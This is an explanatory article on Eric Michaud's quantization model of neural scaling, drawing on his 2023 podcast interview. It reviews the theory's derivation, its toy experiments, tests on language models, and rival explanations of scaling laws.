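# Eric Michaud on the quantization model of neural scaling (The Inside View, 2023)

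## The interview and the question it addresses

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory about what large neural networks learn that small ones do not. According to the theory, a network's competence consists of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. A network either has a given piece or lacks it, and making the network larger mainly adds pieces. Eric Michaud, then a PhD student in physics at MIT, developed the theory with Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and his supervisor Max Tegmark. In the summer of 2023 he explained it to Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast The Inside View.

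The episode, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, is a loose conversation. Trazzi had proposed the interview at a party the day before, and the two talked without preparation while hiking in the hills above Berkeley. Michaud's homepage dates the episode to July 2023. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had first set out the theory four months earlier, and the conversation is based on that version, dated 23 March. Michaud gives figures from memory and hedges nearly everything he says. Where he is vague, the paper usually has the exact statement.

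Michaud earned a mathematics degree at Berkeley, where he also worked with radio astronomers on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. In 2020 he interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's alignment group, where he met people who worry about advanced AI. The next year he joined Tegmark's group, having read Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* as a freshman. He finished his PhD in 2025 and was at the Astera Institute by April 2026.

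### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Michaud opened his December 2023 talk, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by asking how scaling changes what neural networks learn, which is the question behind the paper of the same title. Explaining why this is hard to answer requires a few definitions.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The models Michaud used had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The loss measures the model's error. In bits, it is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is one bit if that probability was one half, ten bits if it was 1 in 1,024, and zero if the model was certain of the token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers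 that determine its calculations, in many small steps that tend to reduce the loss.

Average loss over a large body of text falls in a very regular way as a model gets more parameters, more data or more training steps. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. Its shape is a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. For the number of parameters *N*, the loss *L* follows

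*L* ∝ *N*^(−α),

which gives a straight line of slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. With that exponent, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by about 17 per cent, and halving it would take a model more than four thousand times larger. The returns are poor but predictable, and a developer can estimate the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones.

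Particular abilities improve much less smoothly. One example from the paper is the text "2534 + 7261 = ". There are too many pairs of numbers this size to memorize the answers efficiently, so a model that reliably continues the text correctly has to be able to add. When researchers test tasks one by one, they often find that smaller models fail and that the ability appears at some larger scale. They call this an emergent ability, though they disagree about how many of these jumps result from how they score the tasks.

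The average loss improves smoothly, while at least some of its components seem to improve in jumps. Michaud suggests that these are compatible because the average covers so many jumps. When a model learns a fact that saves five bits on one prediction in a million, its average loss falls by five millionths of a bit, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve. Whether many such steps add up to a power law or to some other smooth curve depends on how common each piece of knowledge is, and the theory needs a specific assumption about that.

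### Why Michaud thinks the work bears on AI risk

Early in the interview, Trazzi asked how any of this helps make sure that people are alive at the end of the century. Michaud answered that part of the risk from advanced AI exists because nobody understands very well how the models work inside. He said that if researchers could rigorously follow a model's computations, and one day even see how it reasons about deception, they might avoid some of the worst failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

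Michaud compared deep learning to the age of steam, a comparison he did not claim as his own. People had working steam engines before they had modern thermodynamics, and they now have working neural networks without a theory of them. Scaling laws are the sort of empirical regularity that makes him think there is a theory to find. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), which Michaud co-authored, repeats the comparison and adds the airplane, which engineers developed partly by trial and error and which then helped motivate aerodynamic theory.

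A theory of steam engines also helps people build better engines, which complicates the analogy as an argument for safety. Michaud acknowledged this, calling the work "a little bit risky" because a researcher might discover something that "accelerates things", meaning progress in what AI systems can do. He still felt that more understanding was good on net. The tension is clearer in the 2026 paper, which lists better performance for the same computing budget and faster training among the practical benefits of a theory. Simon and colleagues also make a fuller case on safety than Michaud did on the hike. They argue that some regulation of AI will probably be necessary, and that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. To the objection that AI will understand itself before people do, they reply in part that human oversight will still be needed,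 and that a theory people can follow will help them provide it.

All of this supports the view that a theory would be useful for safety. But Michaud's argument also depends on the theory helping safety more than capabilities, which this evidence does not establish.

### Two pictures of what a network learns

Michaud described two ways of thinking about what goes on inside a neural network, and they lead to different expectations about scale.

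On one view, a network is a general-purpose function approximator. The data lie on a manifold, a curved surface (perhaps with many dimensions) inside the far larger space of all possible inputs, and the correct predictions form a function on that surface. A bigger network approximates the same function at a finer resolution everywhere, so nothing has to be learned suddenly. This view leads fairly naturally to a power law. If a network with *N* parameters can divide a *d*-dimensional surface into about *N* patches, the width of each patch shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*). If the error scales as a fixed power of that width, it also falls as a fixed power of *N*, with an exponent set by the dimension of the data.

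On the other view, a network is a collection of algorithms, each of which performs a specialized computation. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, call the part that carries out one such computation a circuit or mechanism. Michaud admitted that he had no very precise definition of a circuit, but he meant a set of components that together implement something specific, even if they might make little sense one at a time. He got this way of framing the question from Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist he worked with as an undergraduate, who had been interested in whether the functional unit of the brain is the neuron, a group of neurons, or a group of groups. In language models, the single neuron looked like a poor candidate, since many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, possibly because the network stores more features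 than it has independent directions to store them in.

The theory belongs to the collection-of-algorithms view. Michaud and colleagues call each indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. The name can be confusing because engineers already use "quantization" for storing a network's numbers at low precision, an unrelated technique.

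Michaud did not claim to know which picture is right for language. He told Trazzi it was useful to have a counterpoint to the story in which everything is smooth. In 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that the reason for the power law was still unknown. Their candidate explanations include the dimension of the data manifold and power laws hidden in the structure of the task, and they cite Michaud's paper, among others, for the second.

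### Induction heads

Michaud's example of an algorithm inside a network was induction. Suppose an article introduces a chemist named Orla Venk, and "Orla" appears again three paragraphs later. A good language model will give "Venk" a high probability of coming next, even if the two words never occurred together in its training data. In general, if B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Michaud's own version used one more token, with the model predicting C when A B reappears after an earlier A B C. A table of which words tend to follow which could not do this, because the rule works for almost any tokens.

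Attention heads carry out induction. They are components of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and they carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. In the simplest form of the mechanism, a head in one layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head proper, which must be in a later layer because it uses these records, finds a position whose record matches the current token. If the current token is A, it finds the B that followed an earlier A, because B's record is A, and raises the probability that B comes next.

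*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studies how this arises. In language models of every size they examined, provided the model had more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, visible as a bump in the training loss. In the same phase the models acquired most of their ability to learn from context, measured by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near its beginning. Because this timing alone is weak evidence that the heads cause the improvement, the researchers also changed the architecture in ways that altered whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement changed accordingly. They considered the evidence stronger for small models than for large ones.

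The bump makes induction a slightly unusual example for Michaud's purposes. Text repeats itself so often that learning this one ability visibly changes the average loss. Most quanta, if they exist, would be needed far too rarely to do that, so a researcher would have to look at the right individual predictions to see a model learn them.

### What "discrete" means in a continuous system

Trazzi asked in what sense anything in a network can be discrete, since a network is entirely floating-point arithmetic and training changes its numbers by small amounts. Michaud brought up the two pictures and induction in response.

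Michaud granted most of the point. He said training moves smoothly through the space of possible parameter settings, and nothing about it is fundamentally discrete. One could even measure progress toward any given algorithm as the distance from the current parameters to a setting that would implement it, and watch that distance shrink during training. But an algorithm with several parts needs all of them in place before it is much use. In practice, judging by the loss, the ability is partly present for only a short window, roughly absent before it and roughly present afterwards, which is all that "discrete" means in the paper.

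A small calculation shows how smooth motion can produce this. Suppose an ability has two parts in series, with strengths *a* and *b*, so that the whole works at strength *ab*, and suppose that full strength is 1. If training reduces the squared error (1 − *ab*)²/2 by gradient descent, each part grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the other:

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *ab*),  d*b*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *ab*).

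While *a* and *b* are both tiny, they barely grow. If they start out equal, their product *p* = *ab* follows an S-shaped curve given by d*p*/d*t* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). Starting from one millionth, *p* takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10 per cent, then only 2.2 more to climb from 10 to 90 per cent. A smaller starting value makes the wait longer but doesn't change how long the climb takes. This is the smallest possible deep linear network, one of the settings in which, according to Simon and colleagues, simple mathematics fully captures learning. Real circuits have more parts and more complicated dynamics.

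Later work on induction heads has partly realized the progress measure Michaud imagined. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved that, for a minimal version of the task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameter space. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. They also found that, for long inputs, the time before it appears grows roughly with the square of the input length. At least in this simplified setting, the jump has a continuous and fairly predictable cause, as Michaud had said it would.

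His definition makes discreteness a matter of degree, since it depends on what fraction of training an ability takes to form. An ability that took half of training would not count. Induction heads form in small and large models alike, so they are evidence about suddenness during training, not across model sizes. An emergent ability, in the original puzzle, is one that small models never acquire, however long they train. To explain such abilities, Michaud and his co-authors need a further assumption, that a small network has room for only so many quanta and learns the most useful ones first.

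## How discrete skills produce a smooth scaling law

Michaud and colleagues derive the scaling law from three conjectures, together called the quantization hypothesis. The first is that many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and that a network's loss depends only on which of them it has learned. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others and that a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, so a bigger network gets further down the same list. The third is that the quanta's use frequencies, meaning the share of predictions on which each one helps, follow a power law. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud contrasted basic grammar, which is useful very often, with knowing where Max Tegmark works, which might help with one prediction in a million or a billion.

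### From a list of skills to a power law

Number the quanta from the most used to the least, and let *p*ₖ be the use frequency of quantum *k*. The conjecture about frequencies is then

*p*ₖ = *k*^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly usefulness drops off. The term ζ(α+1), which is the sum of *k*^(−(α+1)) over every *k*, is there only to make the frequencies add up to one. They can add up to one because the derivation assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. Michaud and his co-authors call such predictions monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene.

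Suppose also that learning a quantum lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the predictions where it helps, with the same *a* and *b* for every quantum. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still has the higher loss wherever it needs a later one, so its average loss is

*L*ₙ = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (the total frequency of all quanta after the *n*th).

For large *n*, the integral of *k*^(−(α+1)) from *n* to infinity is a good approximation to the sum of the corresponding terms. The integral equals *n*^(−α)/α, which gives

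*L*ₙ − *a* ≈ (*b* − *a*) *n*^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)).

The left-hand side is the excess loss, which the network could still remove by learning more quanta. It is proportional to *n*^(−α), a power law.

If α = 0.4, the most common quantum helps with about 32 per cent of predictions, the tenth with 1.3 per cent and the hundredth with 0.05 per cent. All the quanta after the hundredth together help with about 13 per cent, so a network that has learned the first hundred can still improve a lot by learning the rarer ones. Learning ten times as many quanta reduces the excess loss to about 40 per cent of its previous value, a factor of 10^(−0.4). The curve soon looks smooth because the *n*th quantum removes only a fraction α/*n* of the excess loss, which is 0.4 per cent at *n* = 100.

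Assuming that every quantum gives the same gain when it is used is convenient but slightly implausible, since a rare fact may save more bits than a common one. Michaud and his co-authors also worked out a version in which a network that lacks a quantum falls back on the token's overall frequency. Rare quanta then save more, and the excess loss scales as *n*^(−α) plus a term in *n*^(−α) log *n*, which is still close to a power law when *n* is large.

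### What parameters, data and training time buy

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *C*, a network with *N* parameters has room for about *N*/*C* quanta, and the excess loss falls as *N*^(−α).

The number of quanta a network learns grows more slowly with data than with parameters. Assume that a network needs at least τ examples that use a quantum to learn it. A training set of *D* examples contains about *Dp*ₖ that use quantum *k*, so the last quantum the network can learn is the one for which *Dp*ₙ = τ. Solving for *n* gives *n* ∝ (*D*/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as *D*^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, a quantum ten times further down the list is about 25 times rarer (10^1.4). Learning ten times as many quanta therefore takes ten times the parameters but about 25 times the data.

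This argument applies when the network trains on a fixed dataset many times. When it trains on each example only once, training time may be the limit instead. If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ, the exponent for training steps is also α/(α+1).

Marcus Hutter published a similar account of data scaling in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), which Michaud and his co-authors describe as arguably the closest prior work. In Hutter's model, a learner picks up a feature after seeing it once, and features with power-law frequencies produce a power law on average. Individual learning curves vary a lot because they depend on which rare features happen to appear. A feature expected to appear once has a 37 per cent chance of being absent. Requiring many examples before a feature is learned reduces this variance, since a count of around 100 typically varies by only about ten per cent.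 The 2023 paper also extends the idea to parameters and applies it to real networks.

The exponent does not depend on the size of the threshold. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proved this in a more general version of the same long-tail argument, which covers Hutter's threshold of one occurrence as well as higher thresholds.

### Multitask sparse parity

To see whether real networks can behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with the structure the theory requires. Each input is a string of 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is on, indicating which of 500 subtasks applies. The other 100 are random task bits. Each subtask has its own set of three task bits, and the correct answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

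Parity is a good choice because using only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve a network's accuracy. A network that uses two of the three bits does no better than guessing, since the third flips the answer half the time.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples. During training, the loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different subtasks, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. Similarly, networks went from failing at a given subtask to succeeding once the training set or the network passed a certain size, with the common subtasks generally coming first. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the random starting parameters influence which subtasks a network learns.

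The exponents fit less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. This is partly because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as *p*ₖ^(−0.81) instead of *p*ₖ^(−1), but correcting for that only raises the prediction to about 0.35. Some of the remaining gap is probably because the derivation assumes infinitely many, increasingly rare quanta, while the experiment had only 500 subtasks. For data, the number of subtasks learned grew about as predicted, but the loss fell faster than predicted when α was small. Michaud and his co-authors suspect this happened because they stopped each run at its lowest average test loss, before the network had learned everything it could.

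The experimenters built the separate subtasks and their frequencies into the data, so neither is a discovery. They found that the networks learned each subtask abruptly, and the common ones first. This shows that many sudden jumps can average out to a scaling law when the data have this structure. It doesn't show whether language has the same structure. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) note in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that theorists have since proved similar results for multitask sparse parity and two other simplified problems.

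### Testing the exponents

Nobody can observe α directly in language, but the theory relates two measurable exponents. It predicts that the parameter exponent is α and the data exponent is α/(α+1), so each determines the other, and the data exponent must be smaller. Some other theories predict that the two are equal.

In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Michaud and his co-authors plotted pairs of exponents from earlier studies against this prediction. Michaud told Trazzi that the result was "a total mess". Many of the points had a data exponent smaller than the parameter exponent, as the theory requires, but others did not, and in OpenAI's 2020 study of language models the data exponent was larger. He found Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide a computing budget between parameters and data, "somewhat encouraging". Its published exponents were 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data.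 The quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, so the published value was slightly closer to the prediction than to the parameter exponent.

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Chinchilla's data and got exponents that no longer supported the quantization model, about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With a parameter exponent of 0.35, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.26, and for any positive α it predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters. For the Pythia models, the measured exponent was instead lower than predicted. Their parameter exponent of 0.083 implies about 0.077 for training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured between 0.037 and 0.06.

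The difference between the exponents for Pythia (0.083) and Chinchilla (0.34) probably comes partly from curve fitting. Chinchilla's formula includes a constant for the loss that no model can remove, while the Pythia fit treats the whole loss as a power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the constant can make an exponent look less than half as large as it is. This is another reason to be cautious when comparing exponents across studies.

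*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), which Michaud co-authored, later offered an explanation for nearly equal exponents. It questioned the assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/*p*ₖ. When a network was trained on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, it took only about twice as long to learn the rarer task. It made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one, a pattern the paper calls the domino effect.

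Their explanation concerns the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes. In plain gradient descent, a skill that comes up a tenth as often produces a tenth of the gradient and takes ten times as long to learn. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales its steps so that their size depends much less on the size of the gradient. While the network is learning a common skill, that skill's gradient largely determines the direction of each step. Once the network has learned it, that gradient vanishes and the network learns the next skill with steps of nearly full size. In the extreme case, every skill takes equally long to learn, so the time to learn *n* skills is proportional to *n*. The exponent for training steps is then α, the same as for parameters.

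Liu and colleagues quote the refit as 0.34 and 0.37 and consider equal exponents more in line with the published results, though they do not claim that their model fully describes scaling. They returned to multitask sparse parity with several settings of Adam, and the best-performing settings tended to give exponents between the two predictions.

This is a reasonable defence of quanta, but it makes the original test much weaker. For a parameter exponent of 0.35, the theory now allows any data exponent from 0.26 to 0.35, depending on the optimizer. Zou and colleagues also loosen the theory by letting the number of patterns a network can hold grow as *N*^γ, with γ at most 1. The parameter exponent becomes γα, and the refitted Chinchilla values then fit exactly if α is about 0.59 and γ about 0.6. A theory this flexible can fit most pairs of exponents, so a match is weak evidence for it.

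### Parameters and data together

The 2023 model treats parameters and data as separate limits that never interact. A network learns as many quanta as it has room for or as many as its data contain enough examples of, whichever is smaller. If it has room for 1,000 but the data contain enough examples for only 500, a network twice the size does no better. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, so developers can trade one resource for the other. Michaud and his co-authors list the omission of this trade-off among the model's limitations.

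Chinchilla's formula goes too far the other way. It is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *E* is the irreducible loss and the exponents are free. Because the two terms simply add, extra data reduce the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They let the models go through the text repeatedly and tuned the training for each of the 20 combinations. The benefit of extra data grew with model size, as one would expect if small models lack the capacity to use it.

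They then fitted a joint law based on the quantization model,

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N* + *B*/*U*^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where *U* is the number of unique tokens. The expression in brackets is the reciprocal of the number of quanta learned, up to a constant. Both resources now affect that number, and if either becomes unlimited the formula reduces to the power law for the other. A variant, SoftQ, has one more constant, ρ, which controls how strongly the scarcer resource dominates. Setting ρ to 1 gives the quanta law, and a very large ρ gives the hard limit of the 2023 model. For comparison they also fitted a law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) that discounts repeated data. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, on losses of around 3.

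| Law | Constants to fit | Error on all 20 combinations | Error in predicting the 400-million-token results from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.0265 | 0.0311 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.0233 | 0.0325 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0150 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 |

The quanta law roughly halves Chinchilla's error with one fewer constant, and the four laws rank in the same order on another group's results. This is probably the theory's best quantitative result on language so far. It is less clear that quanta explain the fit. The rule for combining the two limits does not follow from the hypothesis, and the best value of ρ was about 0.8, far from the hard limit. Xu and colleagues also did not try a version of SoftQ with a free data exponent, so the fit doesn't directly test the relation between the exponents. And α is supposed to be a property of the text, but SoftQ's best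 value was 0.14 on their own results and 0.59 on the other group's, even though both groups trained on text from the same collection.

### Rival explanations

Other theories produce power laws without discrete skills. In the best known, the manifold theory, a network with *N* parameters covers a *d*-dimensional data surface with patches of width proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derive the exponent in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022). If the network's output is roughly linear within each patch, the error shrinks as the square of the width. The excess loss is roughly the square of the error, so it falls as *N*^(−4/*d*). An exponent of 0.083 would then correspond to a dimension of about 48.

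One advantage of this theory is that researchers can measure the dimension *d* without looking at a scaling curve. Sharma and Kaplan did this on artificial problems where they could vary *d*, and the exponents changed roughly as predicted. Related theories also predict equal exponents for parameters and data, and the exponents in the Chinchilla refit are close to equal. However, the theory does not explain abilities that appear suddenly.

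Cagnetta and colleagues start from the statistics of text instead. Words that are far apart are only weakly correlated, and a model needs enough data to distinguish a weak correlation from chance. Suppose the correlation between tokens *n* positions apart falls as *n*^(−β). The sampling noise in a corpus of *P* tokens falls as *P*^(−1/2), so the model can use context up to a distance of about *P*^(1/(2β)). Suppose also that when the model can use *n* tokens of context, the gap between its uncertainty about the next token and the floor of that uncertainty falls as *n*^(−γ) (this γ is unrelated to the one in *Effective Frontiers*). Substituting the usable distance for *n* shows that the excess loss falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

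Both exponents are properties of the text, and the formula has no adjustable constants. The researchers measured γ as about 0.33 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and 0.27 for a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained transformers of two designs on each, and the loss fell at close to the predicted rate. The quantization model has made no comparably successful prediction, because nobody can independently measure the use frequencies accurately enough. However, the estimate of γ comes from the losses of trained models, the two corpora are small by current standards, and the theory covers scaling with data but not with parameters. It also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever lies within its usable context. The theory doesn't rule out quanta, but it predicts the exponent without assuming they exist.

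Barkeshli and colleagues challenge an assumption that the quantization model shares with several rivals, that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. The walks visit the points almost equally often, and correlations along a walk decay exponentially, so the data contain no power law. The loss still followed a power law, with exponents averaging about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Measured by squared error, a power law fitted the curves for data 24 times better than an exponential did, and the curves for parameters nearly seven times better.

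The data half of this result is fairly easy to explain. The learner only has to learn a table of probabilities, and one that counted transitions would have an excess loss proportional to 1/*D*, because its estimates get steadily more precise. Neither this counting argument nor the quantization model explains the fall with parameters. If a thousand quanta were all equally useful, the quantization model would predict a loss that falls in a straight line on linear axes and reaches its floor when the network has learned the last quantum.

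Random walks are far simpler than language, and their exponents are much larger than Chinchilla's. But Barkeshli and his co-authors also trained on text from increasingly simple language models, down to one that picks each word based only on the previous word. As the text got simpler, the parameter exponent changed steadily, while the data exponent stayed at around 0.5. This is hard to explain if both exponents depend on how often different skills are needed, since predicting such simple text surely takes far fewer skills than predicting English. Language may still have quanta with power-law frequencies, but a power law in the loss is weak evidence for them.

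## Evidence from language models, and forecasting new abilities

Average loss cannot show whether language has quanta, so Michaud and his co-authors also looked at the loss on individual predictions. They ran each of seven Pythia models, the largest more than 300 times the size of the smallest, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The average loss of the six smaller models gave the exponent of 0.083 mentioned earlier. The largest model departed from the trend, so they left it out of the fit.

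### Loss on single tokens

The loss on individual tokens often changes quite differently from the average loss. On some tokens it stays high and then falls to nearly zero from one model size to the next, though on most it improves at several sizes. Michaud told Trazzi that the sharp drops seemed to involve facts more often, and that the smooth curves might reflect many heuristics that each help a little.

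The distribution of losses also differs from that in the toy task, where losses cluster at two values, one for solved subtasks and one for unsolved ones. In language, losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but there is no second peak. Most of the average loss comes from tokens with a loss of five to ten bits.

Michaud and his co-authors take a single sharp drop in a token's loss as the sign that the token is monogenic. They call a token polygenic if its loss improves at several model sizes, because they think larger models have learned more of the quanta that help predict it.

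This makes the hypothesis very hard to contradict. A sharp curve counts as one quantum and a gradual curve as several, so any falling curve fits. Michaud and his co-authors acknowledged that the two labels presuppose the hypothesis, and that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to suppose that most tokens depend on many discrete quanta.

Polygenic tokens also violate the derivation's assumption that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. This matters little if the reductions in loss from different quanta add up, because the average loss still depends on the sum, over all quanta, of each one's frequency times its reduction in loss. But if one quantum is useless without another, frequency alone no longer determines which is worth learning first.

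The polygenic reading can be tested in at least one way, by looking for steps in the loss curves of individual tokens. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one that the tasks shared. On the task they highlight, the loss fell to about half a bit when the network learned the first part, stayed there for a while, and collapsed when it learned the second. If some tokens in ordinary text depend on two or three quanta, their loss should also fall in steps, but seven model sizes are too few to distinguish steps from a gradual decline.

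### Searching for the quanta

Michaud and his co-authors also tried to find quanta directly, by grouping predictions that seem to use the same part of the network. They judged this by comparing gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token is a list of how fast the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same circuit, small changes to that circuit should affect both in similar ways, so their gradients should point in similar directions.

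The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its input and output tables. They picked 10,000 tokens that the model had predicted with at least 90 per cent probability, since a model that can't predict a token presumably has no mechanism for it. They excluded tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these are common and the method had trouble grouping them.

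They computed a gradient for each of the 10,000 tokens, then the cosine similarity for each of the roughly 50 million pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, so it is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. They then used spectral clustering to group the tokens by similarity. This method treats the tokens as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar tokens, and cuts the network so that most of the strong links stay inside a group. The user has to choose the number of groups, which was 400 for the main results.

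Many of the groups make sense. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud mentions one for the "t" in "don't", one for the comma after "however", and one for the line breaks in text of fixed width, a skill that interpretability researchers later analyzed in detail. He also said that "some of them are junk". In most groups the model predicts the same token every time, but Michaud and his co-authors inspected the groups by hand and found that the predictions usually shared a reason as well. A group for continuing numerical sequences is better evidence that the method does more than sort predictions by output, because the correct tokens in that group differ.

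However, the procedure has to put every token in exactly one group, so it imposes discreteness itself, as Michaud pointed out to Trazzi. It would return 400 groups even for a network that had no quanta.

The group sizes offer a more quantitative check. If each group is a quantum, its size should be proportional to how often that quantum is used. The sizes should fall along a line of slope −(α+1), or about −1.08 for Pythia, when plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. Michaud and his co-authors repeated the clustering with many different numbers of groups and measured the slope along the outer edge of the curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000. They got about −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty to be at least 0.2, so the two values are compatible. In the interview, Michaud called this "a very tentative result".

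The evidence is even weaker than that suggests. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to an α of 0.24, nearly three times the value from the scaling curve, and with an uncertainty of 0.2, α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both Pythia's parameter exponent and Chinchilla's, so the test was very unlikely to fail.

As a control, Michaud and his co-authors also tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the slope to −1.4, and it returned about −1.1. If it flattened the slope for language by the same amount, the true value there would be about −1.5, well outside the stated uncertainty. The bias may be different for language, but a method that misses a known slope by 0.3 can't confirm a predicted one to within 0.2. The groups are some evidence that a small model has recognizable skills, but they provide very little evidence about whether the use frequencies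 follow the predicted power law.

### Are the jumps real?

The idea that abilities appear suddenly was already in dispute when Michaud spoke to Trazzi. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tasks. Steady improvement can look sudden when only a perfect answer earns credit. For an answer ten tokens long, if the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

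This objection doesn't apply to the Pythia curves, because the loss on a single token is a continuous measure with no pass/fail threshold. But even a sudden drop in loss can hide gradual change. Barak, Edelman and colleagues showed in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that a network learning sparse parity makes steady internal progress while its loss barely changes. Michaud's definition of discreteness allows for this, since it only concerns the effect on the loss.

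Noise is a bigger problem. The original Pythia suite has one training run for each size, and the outcome of a run depends partly on its random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the seed affects how well a model predicts a given token, some losses will drop sharply between two sizes by chance, and a search through 10 million tokens will find many of them. Michaud and his co-authors raised this possibility in 2023 and wanted several runs per size to test it. When Michaud checked several seeds in 2026, he found that many of the sharp drops depended on the seed.

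*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar from a larger collection of runs. It extended the suite to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Benchmark scores were largely stable across seeds, apart from two unusual runs at the largest size, but individual answers varied much more. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement is presumably due to guessing, and van der Wal and colleagues did not examine single-token losses. Still, runs of the same size seem to learn about the same amount but not quite the same things.

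Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a case where the jumps were real but depended on the random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained one model per size would see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement depending on the seeds.

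They found the same split in a language model answering multiple-choice questions. They took the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format. The others scored 25 per cent or more, where 25 per cent is what guessing among four options would give. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored in the higher group. The loss on the questions also split into two groups, although the loss on the training text did not, so the pass mark cannot fully explain the split in scores.

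These results support the quantization hypothesis's first conjecture, since a given network in Zhao and colleagues' experiments mostly either has the skill or lacks it. They weaken the second conjecture, that well-trained networks learn the same quanta in the same order, because near the threshold, size and data seem to determine only the probability of learning a skill. The results also complicate the test Michaud and his co-authors proposed in 2023, which was whether a token's loss falls smoothly when averaged over seeds. All-or-nothing learning would produce a smooth average if the chance of success rose gradually. Checking whether the losses of separate runs form two clusters would be more informative. This takes many runs per model size, and these experiments used small or partly retrained models, so the question is still open for ordinary pretraining.

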